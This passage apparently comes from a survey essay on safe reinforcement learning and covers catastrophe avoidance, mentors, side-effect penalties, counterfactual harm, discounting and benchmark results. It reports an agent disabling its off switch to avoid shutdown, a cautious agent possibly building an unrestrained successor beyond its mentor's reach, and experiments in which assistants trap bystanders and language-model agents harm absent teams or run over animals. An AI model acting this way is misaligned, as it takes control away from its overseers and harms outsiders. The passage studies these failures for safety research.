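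An agent that averages over that belief and plans as if the average were the truth can overestimate its chance of avoiding catastrophe. Suppose a bridge home is either sound or permanently broken, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each attempt to cross succeeds with probability 50%, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to get home eventually. Its true chance of getting home is 50%, however many times it tries. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) gives a related proof that a planner cannot avoid an irreversible outcome if its neural network predicts only the average next state.

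Knowing that a safe way home exists is not enough if the agent doesn't know which way it is. If the route leads through one of two mountain passes and the other is fatal, the agent could choose the wrong one on its way back. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require a single return policy that succeeds with probability δ across all the environments the agent considers possible. Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves large cases efficiently. Their algorithm instead enforces a stricter condition that it can compute, which includes a deduction for each transition the agent is unsure about.

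The method was tested on a simulated rover exploring two square kilometres of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so any crater could trap it. The table shows how much each setting reduced the rover's uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
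| no requirement | 3,214 |

The unrestricted rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that planned with averages did no better, even with a nominal requirement of 98%. Caution improved exploration in this test, which covered only one simulated area.

The rover did not know where the craters were, but its designers knew that slopes were the danger and gave it satellite measurements of the heights. The catastrophe was unknown in its location and not in its kind. The requirement also permits any harm that leaves the way home open, such as running somebody over, which is one motive for separate measures of side effects. And it inherits a weakness of discounting, since the recall comes with probability 1 − γ at each step. At the value used for Mars, 0.999, a plan that is certain to trap the rover after 5,000 steps still counts as more than 99% safe. (The algorithm makes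 a new plan after every step, which should help, because the trap gains weight as it gets closer.)

### An advisor who avoids traps

Kosoy's agent can hand any decision to an advisor, whose action then takes effect as if it were the agent's own. The advisor never enters a trap, meaning a state that permanently lowers the achievable reward, and in every state it has at least a small probability ε of taking the best action. This is enough even if most of the advisor's actions are unproductive.

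The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both an environment and how the advisor would behave in it. It then works in intervals:

1. It draws a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current belief, and plans as if that hypothesis were true.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action cannot be a trap under any of them, and the agent takes it.
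3. Otherwise it delegates, watches what the advisor does and updates its belief.
4. It drops hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold.

In the two-door example, the agent has two hypotheses about which door is good. Whichever door it favours, the advisor would never open that door under one of the hypotheses, so the agent delegates. The advisor opens the good door, and the agent learns which hypothesis is true after delegating only once.

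Kosoy proves that regret, as a share of the highest possible return, is at most of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), and that the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999999 makes the effective horizon 10,000 times longer, but it lowers the regret bound by a factor of ten and raises the number of delegations only tenfold. A high discount factor makes this result meaningful, because the agent then loses nearly everything if it falls into a trap.

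The weak point is the list of hypotheses, which must be finite and include the true one. The bound grows as N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. With 1,000 hypotheses, ignoring constants, the effective horizon must exceed 10^18 steps before the bound rules out complete failure. The agent also has a small chance of dropping the true hypothesis in step 4, after which its safety check gives little assurance.

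### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

A robot may never see exactly the same state twice, so a finite list of environments describes its circumstances poorly. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) instead assume that the agent can tell how similar two situations are. The agent can ask a mentor to show what they would do, and it aims to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor does.

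Performance is measured by the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run, which is the product of the probabilities of avoiding it at each step. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's, and total regret has to approach zero. A small average loss per step would not be enough, because small risks add up over a long run, as they do in fast mode.

Their first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help in a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Suppose the possible situations fall into 10,000 regions, each with its own correct action out of two, and an answer in one region doesn't help the agent in the others. Over a million steps, an agent with 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 regions unexplored and guesses wrong about 450,000 times. If similar situations carry similar risks,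 each mistake may have only a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe on average, but the agent still has only about a 1 in 77,000 chance of getting through all million steps without one.

The positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough that an agent could learn it if mistakes were harmless. The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers it when the candidate's action differs from the mentor's. At each step it picks a candidate and finds the most similar situation in which the mentor took the action the candidate would take now. If that situation is too different from the present one, the agent asks the mentor what to do. Otherwise it takes the candidate's action. Mistakes become rare as the agent learns, and the similarity check limits the harm each one can do, so both the total regret and the share of steps on which the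 agent asks for help approach zero as runs get longer.

The 2025 paper extends this guarantee from survival to reward. The agent and the mentor each act from the same starting state, so an agent that makes an irreversible error gets no credit for acting well afterwards. Plaut and colleagues split regret into how much worse the agent's states are than the mentor's and how much worse its actions are in the states it reaches. Both are small if the agent is nearly as good as the mentor at avoiding irreversible errors in general, and total regret is at most T + 1 times the regret for catastrophe.

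The number of questions is the main practical obstacle. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the bound on the share of steps at which the agent asks a question shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)) over T steps. Leaving out constants, that is 3% of a million steps for n = 1 but 53% for n = 10, where it takes 10^22 steps to bring the share down to 10%. A camera image has far more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues also point out that the agent has to measure similarity perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody knows how to build one. In their example of a spot on an X-ray, if the risk of cancer jumped at a size of 3 mm, the agent's measure would have to treat spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm as dissimilar.

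This agent learns nothing from reward and can only approach the mentor's performance. Kosoy's agent can do better than its advisor because it recognises the best of the many actions the advisor might take.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has nobody to ask for help. In each situation, the agent either follows an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, or abstains for a reward of zero. The policy earns a positive reward in a fully familiar situation, and its reward changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance from there. If that amount is 0.1, the agent can lose at most 1 at a distance of 10 but up to 100 at a distance of 1,000. It can therefore try the policy where the possible loss is small and abstain elsewhere, and its average regret goes to zero if situations keep coming from the same distribution. No algorithm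 can guarantee this when every situation is far from familiar.

The method depends on danger increasing gradually with distance, which is not true of the two doors. It also works only if abstaining is harmless. That may be true of a medical program that declines to give a diagnosis, but a driverless car cannot safely stop steering on a motorway.

### Assuming a loss that has never happened

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (April 2026), Ebtekar and Cohen make an agent cautious through its beliefs. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers it possible to receive −L, where L is large. Unlike a penalty for a known catastrophe, this imagined loss is not tied to any particular event.

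Suppose the two-mode machine has earned 0.9 per step in careful mode for a long time, and the agent assigns a 1% probability to fast mode giving the worst possible reward forever. If the worst reward is 0, the expected reward in fast mode is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 per step, and the agent tries it. If the worst reward is −10, the expected reward is 0.99 − 0.1 = 0.89, and the agent stays in careful mode. An agent that already earns close to the maximum can lose much more than it can gain by trying something new.

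The suspicion comes from the agent's prior, which covers every environment that a computer program could produce and gives shorter programs more weight. For any event E that has never happened, one of these programs matches the true environment until E occurs and gives a reward of −L from then on. No amount of experience without E can distinguish this program from the true environment. If E has a short description, the agent therefore continues to assign the program a noticeable probability.

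A mentor takes over when the agent's predicted value, as a weighted average per step, falls to −1 or below. If the agent assigns probability p to losing L at every step from now on, the value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p, so the mentor takes over once p reaches 2/(L + 1). With L = 999, a probability of 0.2% is enough. The mentor also takes over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from the mentor.

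Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent never causes E before a mentor has done so, provided that

L ≥ 2^(K + C),

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E, and C is a constant. Nobody has to name E beforehand, which is the main attraction of the result. But every extra bit doubles the required L, so an event that takes 30 more bits to describe needs an L about a billion times larger. The program also has to recognise E from the agent's own actions and observations, so harm that leaves no trace there is not covered.

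They also prove that the agent performs about as well as its best mentor, or better, at all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps. The comparison starts from the agent's current position, so a trapped agent can still look optimal, and protection against traps has to come from the other theorem. The agent also gains independence slowly. With γ = 0.99 and the schedule in the proof, random takeovers alone leave the mentor in charge about 70% of the time after a million steps and about 4% after a trillion.

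Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that no computer can run the agent exactly, and that it avoids good novelties along with bad ones. For example, an achievement beyond all its mentors would be an event that has never happened. They have not yet tested a practical approximation, and they leave open whether one would balance safety and performance acceptably.

### When the mentor is unsafe or cannot help

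All the guarantees that involve a mentor depend on the mentor's quality. If the mentor always runs the two-mode machine fast, an agent that copies the mentor has no regret, as Plaut, Zhu and Russell define it, but is certain to fail eventually. Plaut and colleagues respond that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists. This seems right for a new surgical robot, but it is less helpful when the danger exists whether or not anybody builds the agent.

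Kosoy requires an advisor who never loses long-term value. If a damaged dam could burst at any moment until somebody repairs it, every step of delay loses value on average, so the advisor must already be repairing it in the best possible way. The agent is then no use for preventing a catastrophe that its advisor cannot prevent.

An extension of delegative learning relaxes this condition. While the danger lasts, the advisor may lose value at a rate of δ per step, roughly the rate at which the catastrophe strikes, but must still have a small chance of taking the right action. Once the danger is over, the advisor must again avoid all traps. If the best policy removes the danger in τ steps on average, the agent's regret, as a share of the highest possible return, is of order

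δ × τ^(1/4) × (1 − γ)^(−3/4).

With an effective horizon of a trillion steps, a catastrophe rate of one in ten billion and a τ of 16, the bound is about 0.2, ignoring constants. An advisor who never repaired the dam would almost certainly see it burst within that horizon. The agent can therefore succeed where the advisor would fail, but only in a narrow range. At a rate of one in a billion, the bound is 2, which guarantees nothing because a share can't exceed 1.

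Having several mentors does not solve the problem either. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent is about as capable as its best mentor, but its safety guarantee for an event no longer holds once any mentor has caused that event. Adding a bold mentor can therefore make the agent more capable but less safe. The agent may also hand over control in a situation that the mentor would never have entered. For example, a driver who always avoids icy roads is a safe mentor, but not if they have to take over in the middle of a frozen lake. Ebtekar and Cohen also raise the possibility that the agent builds a successor without the same restraints. The mentor may be unable to stop this successor after taking over from the original agent.

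## Whose harm is counted

Harm can fall on the agent itself, on its user (who may lose money or follow dangerous advice) or on external parties, the people and other beings affected by the agent who neither operate nor use it. For example, an agent that can always return home may still run someone over on the way. The standard objective automatically includes only the agent's own loss, which is bounded.

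### The most an agent can lose

Suppose the reward per step is always between 0 and r_max, and a catastrophe ends the run. The agent then loses at most r_max/(1 − γ) in expected discounted reward, because that is the most it could have expected if the run had continued. For the two-mode machine at γ = 0.99, this maximum is 100, and the actual loss is 89.1 if the machine would otherwise have run carefully. The loss is the same whether the catastrophe injures nobody or a thousand people.

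The ceiling on the agent's loss determines how much risk it will take for a given gain. An agent that maximises return accepts a chance q of catastrophe whenever the immediate gain exceeds q times the reward it would lose. With a ceiling of 100, it will accept any risk below 1% for a gain of 1. Raising γ to 0.9999 lifts the ceiling to 10,000 and lowers the threshold to 0.01%, but the threshold still doesn't depend on how many people are hurt. In a run of fixed length, the ceiling also falls towards the end, because an agent with ten steps left can lose at most ten steps' reward.

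*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem as limited liability. In the paper's model, the agent has a budget and its run ends when the budget reaches zero. The agent never bears losses beyond the budget, though the person who deployed it may have to.

In their example, an assistant has a budget of 10 points of user satisfaction and one answer left to give. A satisfied user adds 10 points, a dissatisfied one takes away 20 and a very dissatisfied one takes away 100. A moderately detailed answer satisfies the user 90% of the time and otherwise leaves them dissatisfied, for an average of +7. An extremely detailed answer satisfies them 95% of the time and otherwise leaves them very dissatisfied, for an average of +4.5. But the assistant can lose only the 10 points it has, so for the assistant the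 averages are +8 and +9, and it gives the extremely detailed answer. The prospect of losing future reward makes an agent more cautious, but only to the extent that it has future reward to lose.

A designer who cares about anybody else therefore has to write their harm into the objective.

### Penalising lost options

Listing every possible harm to others is hopeless in a complicated environment. Measures of side effects try to avoid the list by penalising the agent for closing off possibilities. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, replace the reward r with r − βd, where β is a weight and d measures how far the agent has moved the world from a baseline state. They first define how easily an agent in state x can reach state y:

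R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ_r^N],

where N is the number of steps from x to y and γ_r is a separate discount factor. Relative reachability is then the average loss over all states s:

d = average of max{0, R(baseline; s) − R(current; s)}.

When γ_r = 1, R is the probability of ever reaching a state. In a room with one vase, breaking the vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable. These are half of all states, so d = 0.5. An older measure, which depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty for breaking either one vase or a hundred.

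Relative reachability does distinguish the two cases, but less well than one would hope. If each vase can break independently, a second broken vase halves the reachable states again and raises d to 0.75. Ten broken vases raise it to 0.999. If the vases were people, the tenth victim would add about one five-hundredth as much to d as the first. The penalty can never exceed β, so it is bounded, as the agent's own loss is. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others, which might help, but somebody would have to choose the weights.

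The choice of baseline, the state with which the present is compared, also matters. In one gridworld (a small simulated world made of squares), a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. Agents that compared the present with the starting state took the dish off the belt, because eating is irreversible. Comparing the present with what would have happened if the agent had never acted fixes this problem but can cause another. In a second gridworld, an agent with this baseline earned its reward for rescuing a vase from a belt, then put the vase back, so that it broke as it would have done anyway. Comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step avoided both behaviours.

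The discount factor γ_r contributed to the second failure. At γ_r = 1, the measure penalises only irreversible changes. Moving the vase off the belt is reversible, so the agent has no penalty to offset. At γ_r = 0.99, the measure also penalises changes that take time to undo, and the agent put the vase back. Discounting also gives distant options very little value, so the agent incurs almost no penalty for permanently cutting off a state 1,000 steps away.

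The step-by-step comparison also misses delayed effects. If the agent puts an intact vase on the belt, the comparison shows no harm at first, and by the time the vase breaks, doing nothing for one step would no longer have saved it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate what would follow from each of the two states if the agent did nothing more, and compare the simulated futures, weighting the moment k steps ahead by (1 − γ)γ^k. A loss that begins after k steps and then persists has a total weight of γ^k, so at γ = 0.99 a chemical drum that leaks after 1,000 steps again counts for almost nothing.

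*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a case that this repair misses even without heavy discounting. An agent has to open a door to leave a house, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the agent is outside, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to go back and close the door. The paper recommends running the baseline from the start of the task, where the vase stays intact. But with that kind of baseline, an agent put the rescued vase back on the belt. The agent should undo its own effects in the door case but leave them alone in the belt case, and a baseline cannot distinguish the two without some information about which effects people want.

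Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces reachable states with achievable goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random. If Q_i(s, a) is the highest return the agent could still earn under auxiliary reward i after taking action a, the penalty is

Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, do nothing)|,

divided by Σ Q_i(s, do nothing) and multiplied by a weight λ. As few as five random rewards were enough to make the agent avoid side effects that nobody had described to it.

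With a low discount factor γ, the auxiliary values depend mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings, so the penalty discourages movement itself. The best γ in one gridworld was about 0.996, and a γ closer to 1 made the auxiliary returns harder to learn.

Comparing only one step ahead can miss nearly all of a delayed effect. Suppose somebody will switch the agent off unless it disables the switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step it stays on. Disabling the switch now gives 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99. Doing nothing for one step gives 99, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore 1, even though the choice determines whether the agent keeps running. In the experiments, the one-step version disabled the switch unless λ exceeded 1. A version that simulated several steps of inaction did not disable the switch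 and passed all five tests, including one in which the agent had to avoid bumping into a person.

These measures have a deeper limitation as a way to protect other people. They measure what the agent could still do, so an injury to a stranger counts only if it changes that. And because attainable utility preservation penalises changes in either direction, it may penalise curing somebody as heavily as making them ill.

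Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, give a reason to preserve options anyway. Suppose the designer cannot state the true reward yet but will reveal it with probability p at each step. Until then, the agent does best by maximising

(1 − p) × (expected reward now) + p × (expected best return once it knows the true reward),

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. Keeping options open is thus a way of preparing for correction. They tested attainable utility preservation against 1,000 random "true" rewards, each revealed after ten steps. It beat an ordinary agent in 78% of cases in a world with a crate that could get stuck in a corner, but in only 49% in the world with a person walking back and forth. When the true reward did penalise bumping into the person, it won by a wide margin. So the method protected the person well, but the protection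 was worth little by the standard of random goals, most of which have nothing to do with anybody's welfare.

### Adding other people's returns

A more direct approach is to give the agent a share in what happens to others. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, start with an agent that finishes its task before others act in the same environment. When its run ends in state s′, its last reward becomes

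α₁r₁ + γα₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′).

Here r₁ is the agent's ordinary reward, and each V is a guess, with probability P(V), at the future return someone else can expect from s′. The coefficients α₁ and α₂ set the weights on the agent's own reward and on others' expected returns. If everyone acts at the same time, the agent instead receives a share of the others' expected reward at every step.

For the two-mode machine, the second version makes the number of victims matter. Suppose each bystander earns 1 per step while unharmed, a catastrophe reduces this to 0 forever, and the agent gives their rewards the same weight as its own. Each bystander then adds 99 to the penalty for a catastrophe. If each fast step has a 0.001 chance of catastrophe, the agent chooses careful mode only if the penalty exceeds 10.9, so one bystander is enough. If the chance is 0.0001, the penalty must exceed 911, which takes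 at least ten bystanders. Each person's loss still cannot exceed 100, because the agent discounts their future rewards at its own γ.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues point out that an agent may have a reason never to finish its run. If others can expect a return of −50 once the run ends, and waiting carries no penalty, the agent can avoid receiving the −50 by waiting forever. They prove that the agent will finish if there is no discounting, every step carries a penalty and some policy is certain to end the run.

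Adding up returns also lets the agent harm one person if it helps another enough. One variant gives no credit for improvements over the starting state, but Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues concede that the agent might still cause harm and do just enough good to cancel it. Another variant, in the spirit of the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the person who ends up worst off. This protects that person, but the agent can reduce everybody else to that person's level without losing reward.

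### Comparing with what would have happened

Outcomes alone don't show who caused them. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) illustrates this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, so an agent that maximises survival is indifferent between them. But half of the patients killed by treatment 2, or 10% of all patients, would have lived without it, whereas treatment 1 kills nobody.

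Their definition compares a person's utility U under the chosen action with the utility they would have had under a default action:

harm = E[max{0, U(default) − U(actual)}].

The expectation is over what might have happened to the same person. The agent maximises U − λ × harm, where λ sets the agent's aversion to causing harm. In the example, treatment 1 has a harm of 0 and treatment 2 has a harm of 0.1.

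Penalising harm differs from ordinary risk aversion. Suppose an assistant manages an investment with a highly uncertain return and discovers a trade that adds a guaranteed $10. An assistant that penalises variance never chooses the trade, because the trade leaves the variance unchanged. It prefers to shrink or cancel the investment, even though the client accepted the risk. An assistant that penalises harm never lowers the client's expected return, because it does not cause the market's fluctuations.

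Richens and colleagues also applied the definition to doses of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, using a model fitted to clinical trial data. A dose somewhat lower than the one that maximised average benefit reduced expected harm by 90% and average benefit by only 2%.

Whether an action counts as harmful depends on the default action. If the owner of the two-mode machine has always run it fast and treats that as the default, running it fast causes no harm by definition, even if it eventually injures somebody. If careful mode is the default, running it fast is harmful. Krakovna and colleagues mention a similar problem with a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash and almost anything else looks harmless by comparison.

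Calculating harm also takes a causal model, because nobody observes the same patient both with and without treatment. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, face this difficulty in problems with many steps. They subtract from each outcome a penalty for the harm rate, which is the share of people in a given state who do worse under action a than under a reference action a′:

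reward = Y(a) − β × P(Y(a) < Y(a′)).

In the introductory example, four patients each receive surgery or medication at two time points. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but does worse than medication in half the cases. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and lowers the harm rate to a quarter.

They also tested the method on data on 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months. The table shows one set of results, calculated by assuming that a patient's outcomes under different treatments are uncorrelated.

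| Policy | Estimated outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty for harm | 6.06 | 26.8% |
| β = 3 | 5.32 | 12.2% |
| β = 7 | 5.10 | 6.5% |

The estimated share of patients harmed can depend heavily on the assumed correlation. Suppose the average outcome is 1 point higher after surgery than after medication, and each has a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 2. If the two outcomes are perfectly correlated across patients, surgery harms nobody. If they are uncorrelated, it harms 36% of patients, and if they are perfectly opposed, 40%. The observed data would be identical in all three cases. Li and colleagues sensibly recommend trying a range of correlations, but a regulator would still have to decide which one to believe.

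The harm rate also ignores severity, so a slightly worse blood test result counts as much as a death. Li and colleagues define a second measure that includes the size of the loss. Their objective discounts both harm rates and outcomes over time. Although harm is defined for individuals, the penalty applies to the share of the population harmed, so the same patients could be harmed at every step.

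### One limit for everybody, or one each

A designer who prefers limits to penalties must decide whether to limit total harm, the harm to each person, or both. Suppose a delivery robot makes 100 trips, each along one of ten streets, and each street has one resident. Each trip has a 0.1% chance of injuring that street's resident. One street is slightly shorter than the others. The designer considers a limit of 0.1 expected injuries in total, a limit of 0.02 for each resident, or both.

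| Choice of street | Expected injuries, total | Expected injuries, most exposed resident |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest street every time | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| All ten streets in turn | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| One street drawn at random and kept | 0.1 | 0.01 before the draw, 0.1 after |

All three choices satisfy the total limit. If that were the only limit, the robot would use the shortest street every time and one resident would bear all the risk, which the individual limit rules out.

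But if only individual harm is limited, the permitted total grows with the number of residents. If the robot served 1,000 residents, a limit of 0.02 each would permit 20 expected injuries. The designer therefore needs to limit both individual and total harm. A constrained Markov decision process allows this, with a separate cost and Lagrange multiplier for each resident, but that becomes unwieldy in a city and requires knowing who is at risk.

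The lottery in the last row of the table has the same loophole as the coin toss between the machine's two modes. The robot satisfies the individual limit before the draw, but afterwards one resident faces five times the permitted risk. Some people would consider this fair because everyone had the same chance of being unlucky, but the unlucky resident might reasonably ask why the robot could not use the other streets as well. To rule the lottery out, the designer has to apply the limit to each resident after the draw.

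### Evidence on bystanders

Recent experiments suggest that agents neglect people their objective leaves out. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) trained assistants to help a user in a gridworld that also contained a bystander. It measured the bystander's empowerment, which is how much information the bystander's next three actions carry about the resulting state. Empowerment is high if different actions lead to different places and zero if the bystander is stuck. The paper counted an assistant as disempowering if the bystander had less empowerment with it than with an assistant that acted at random.

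They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each set of abilities, and tried two objectives. One assistant maximised the user's empowerment, and the other inferred the user's goal and pursued it.

| What the assistant can do | Layouts with disempowerment: user's empowerment | Layouts with disempowerment: user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
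| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants blocked the bystander's way with boxes or stood on the bystander's goal. Others left a trapped bystander in a corner because freeing them did not help the user. The assistants that pursued an inferred goal repeatedly froze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise. The assistants that maximised the user's empowerment expected the bystander to move at random, so they had less reason to interfere.

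The researchers also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's with equal weight, much as a considerate objective would. Among 106 layouts in which the ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander, the joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward. The worlds are tiny, and the comparison with a random assistant is debatable, since most bystanders would rather know how they would fare with no assistant. The experiment still clearly shows that the objective matters, because in the last row the abilities were identical and only the objective differed.

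Language-model agents can harm outsiders while helping each other. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents did favours for one another. On tasks designed as traps, 43.7% of the completed favours harmed an absent team, although a safe alternative always existed.

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh et al., 2026) tested whether such agents will use extra fuel to spare animals. Nine language models each controlled two tractors harvesting corn for 30 shifts. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel or go round it, usually for two units of fuel. The tractors carried enough fuel to bring in the whole harvest without hitting anything. The instructions listed "morality" as one of three things the crew would be scored on, but did not define it or mention animals.

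The models drove over the animal in anywhere from 0.4% of encounters (GPT-5.6 Terra) to 98.8% (GPT-4o mini). A model lost ten units of fuel when it hit a rock, and every model avoided nearly all the rocks, so the animal deaths were not due to models misunderstanding the controls. GPT-5.6 Terra also harvested the most corn from its own field, so sparing the animals did not ruin the harvest.

When Brazilek and colleagues removed the morality criterion, each of the six reasoning models they compared drove over more than 84% of the animals. Two Claude models each drove over fewer than 1% when told that the treatment of animals would affect the score. Four lines about how to operate the tractor, with no mention of animals, raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate from about 3% to 18%. All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, perhaps because farm animals are somebody's property.

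These models followed written instructions and did not learn from a discounted reward, so the experiment does not test the ceiling on an agent's own loss. But the results fit the view that harm to outsiders counts mainly when the objective mentions it. Mentioning morality without defining it was enough for some models but did almost nothing for others, so it is a poor substitute for naming the harm.

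### Whether later harm counts for less

Once harm to others is in the objective, the designer has to choose a cost discount factor for it. At γ_c = 0.99 and ten steps per second, the weight of an injury halves for every seven seconds it lies in the future. Discounting future welfare at 5% a year would halve it every 14 years, which requires a factor per step that differs from 1 by less than a billionth. So even people who think later harm matters less would not support the values that engineers use to stabilise training.

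Many philosophers reject the milder rate as well. In *Against the Social Discount Rate*, Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit (1992) argue against pure time preference, the view that a harm matters less merely because it comes later. They imagine a 21-year-old who must soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted an extra helping of dessert. They argue that the death is no less bad for coming so long after its cause, and that distance in time has no more moral importance in itself than distance in space. Discounting also compounds, so at 5% a year, one death next year outweighs a billion deaths in 500 years.

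One reply is that the harm may never happen, because somebody may find the leaking drum in time or nobody may live nearby when it leaks. If there is a 1% chance at each step that somebody empties the drum, then γ_c = 0.99 gives exactly the right weight to the leak. Cowen and Parfit accept that we should give less weight to less probable harms, but they object to treating this as a discount for time. A distant harm can be more likely than an imminent one, so no single rate fits them all. In a Markov decision process, the designer can instead include the chance that somebody empties the drum in the transition probabilities, which can differ between hazards.

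Uncertainty also justifies discounting a harm only if it is about the harm itself. The chance that a run will end does not justify discounting a leak that outlasts the run. The same applies to the chance of correction in the 2022 model of Turner and colleagues. Correction does not empty a drum that is already buried, though it can prevent harm that the agent has not yet set in motion.

The other reply concerns opportunity cost. If cleaning up a leak will cost $1,000 in 50 years and investments earn 5% a year, the owner can invest $87 today to cover the bill. Discounting the bill is therefore correct, but it doesn't follow that an injury in 50 years is 8.7% as bad as one today. Compensation might make up for some injuries, but only if the owner invests the money and the victim receives it, and no sum compensates a person for their own death.

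Opportunity cost can also be a reason to delay spending on safety. Suppose preventing an injury costs $100 now and will still cost $100 in 50 years. The owner can prevent one injury now, or invest the money and prevent eleven then. An owner who chooses to prevent the eleven gives a later injury the same weight as a present one.

The case against pure time preference seems convincing for harm to external parties, who have no share in the agent's reward and did not agree to its discount factor. But if every available policy carries some constant risk to others, total undiscounted harm over an endless run is infinite for all of them, so the total cannot rank them. The designer then has to compare harm per year or over a fixed period, such as a century. A fixed period counts an injury in its last year as much as one in its first, but ignores anything that happens after it ends.

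## How much reward safety costs in experiments

For the two-mode machine, simple arithmetic shows that careful mode lowers the expected return by about 1% at γ = 0.99. In larger problems nobody can calculate the best safe policy, so researchers train agents with and without a safety objective and compare the results. Most of these comparisons use simulated robots, and some use language models.

### What Safety Gymnasium measures

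Safety Gymnasium is a collection of simulated robot tasks that grew out of the benchmark by Ray, Achiam and Amodei. It gives each episode (one run of a task) two scores, total reward and total cost. In the navigation tasks, a small robot must reach a goal, push a box, press a button or drive in circles. It incurs cost when it touches a hazard, knocks something over or leaves the permitted area. In the velocity tasks, simulated animals and humanoids earn reward for moving forward and incur cost for exceeding a speed limit. Wagner and colleagues explain that navigation agents also receive small rewards for approaching the goal, so an agent that mostly moves away from it ends up with a negative total reward.

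Experiments usually limit the average cost to 25 per episode. Most episodes last 1,000 steps and an unsafe step usually adds a cost of 1, so a robot at the limit acts unsafely about 2.5% of the time. Since the limit applies to the average, a robot can also meet it with nine episodes of zero cost and one with a cost of 250.

A robot that hits a hazard usually carries on and can still earn reward, so the benchmark measures frequent, reversible harm rather than catastrophes.

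### One algorithm with three objectives

Milosevic and colleagues trained the same base algorithm, MPO, in three ways: with no safety objective, with a limit of 25 on expected cost, and with their survival objective, under which violations shorten the agent's horizon. The table gives reward and cost per episode after one million training steps, for five training runs of each version.

| Task | No safety objective | Expected-cost limit | Survival objective |
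|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (speed limit) | 8,654 / 979 | 2,498 / 48 | 2,021 / 1.6 |
| Ant (speed limit) | 1,136 / 254 | 543 / 34 | 829 / 1.3 |
| Hopper (speed limit) | 1,643 / 410 | 1,269 / 77 | 1,293 / 0.2 |
| Humanoid (speed limit) | 2,395 / 1.2 | 2,500 / 1.1 | 2,683 / 0.3 |
| PointPush (navigation) | 6.3 / 36 | 2.4 / 30 | 1.8 / 13 |
| PointGoal (navigation) | 28.0 / 57 | 12.9 / 30 | 15.6 / 60 |
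| CarButton (navigation) | 26.0 / 250 | 0.5 / 62 | 15.5 / 303 |
| RacecarCircle (navigation) | 1.1 / 11 | 1.0 / 10 | 1.0 / 7 |

Among the speed-limit tasks, HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, had the largest drop in reward, at 71% under the expected-cost limit and 77% under the survival objective. Some loss was inevitable, because the task rewards the agent for moving forward and penalises it for moving fast. The unconstrained agent broke the speed limit at nearly every step.

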